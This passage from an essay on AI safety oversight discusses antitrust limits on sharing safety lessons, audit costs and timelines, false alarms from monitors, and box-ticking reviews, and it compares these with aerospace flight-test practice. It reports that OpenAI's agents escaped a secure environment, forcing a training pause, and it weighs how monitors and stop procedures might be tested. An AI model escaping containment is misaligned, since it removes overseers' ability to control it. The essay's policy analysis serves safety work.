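If one company tells its rivals that a training method is dangerous and that it has stopped using it, the rivals may stop too, and a court might have to decide whether the companies had agreed to do so. Lawyers may prefer to avoid that question by not approving any disclosure. Companies could reduce the legal risk by sharing what happened and which precaution failed, while leaving out prices, launch dates and plans to pause.

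An intermediary could also help. Auditors who work with several developers could pass on general lessons without naming anyone, although Brundage and colleagues note the concern that sharing auditors could let confidential information reach competitors. A government agency could collect incident reports and publish the lessons. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and said it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies.

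A joint review board that could halt any member's model would be much harder to defend than a shared library, because competitors would in effect control one another's products. If such a board is worth having, a legislature should probably create it.

### Delay, false alarms and paperwork

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Continuous monitoring at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so companies would probably worry more about time.

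Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. If a safety board met 28 days before testing, as in Demsher's ideal schedule for Edwards, the wait would be a quarter of that interval, and an audit lasting several months might not finish before the next model was ready. Reviewers would have to start during training and examine each step as it happened. Their approval would also have to lapse when the model changed substantially. Edwards requires a team to recheck an unchanged safety plan every three years, an interval that would be far too long for AI.

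Restarting too soon is also risky. In late September 2026, about a month after OpenAI resumed its largest run, Fortune reported that the company's agents had again escaped a secure environment and that OpenAI was pausing training a second time. An outside review in August might not have prevented this, but it would have given someone else a chance to question the new precautions.

False alarms could be more disruptive than meetings. If a monitor wrongly raised an alarm once in 100,000 tasks, a company running a million tasks a day would get 10 false alarms. If it stopped everything for half an hour each time, it would lose five hours a day, and the staff would soon be tempted to switch the monitor off. It would do better to stop only the affected copies while an engineer investigates, much as Edwards lets unrelated test points continue during a hold. The company would still need a way to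 stop everything if the alarms had a common cause.

The paperwork could also make a company look safer without changing what it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into box-ticking. In aviation, Scaled Composites had a fault tree, three readiness reviews and a permit, but none of them led anyone to block the lever that destroyed SpaceShipTwo. An AI company could fill in every row of the invented worksheet and still let the launch team decide whether an alarm counted. Before approving the first step, reviewers could trigger a stop without warning and see whether the model loses its access, how long that takes, and whether anyone on the launch team can restore it.
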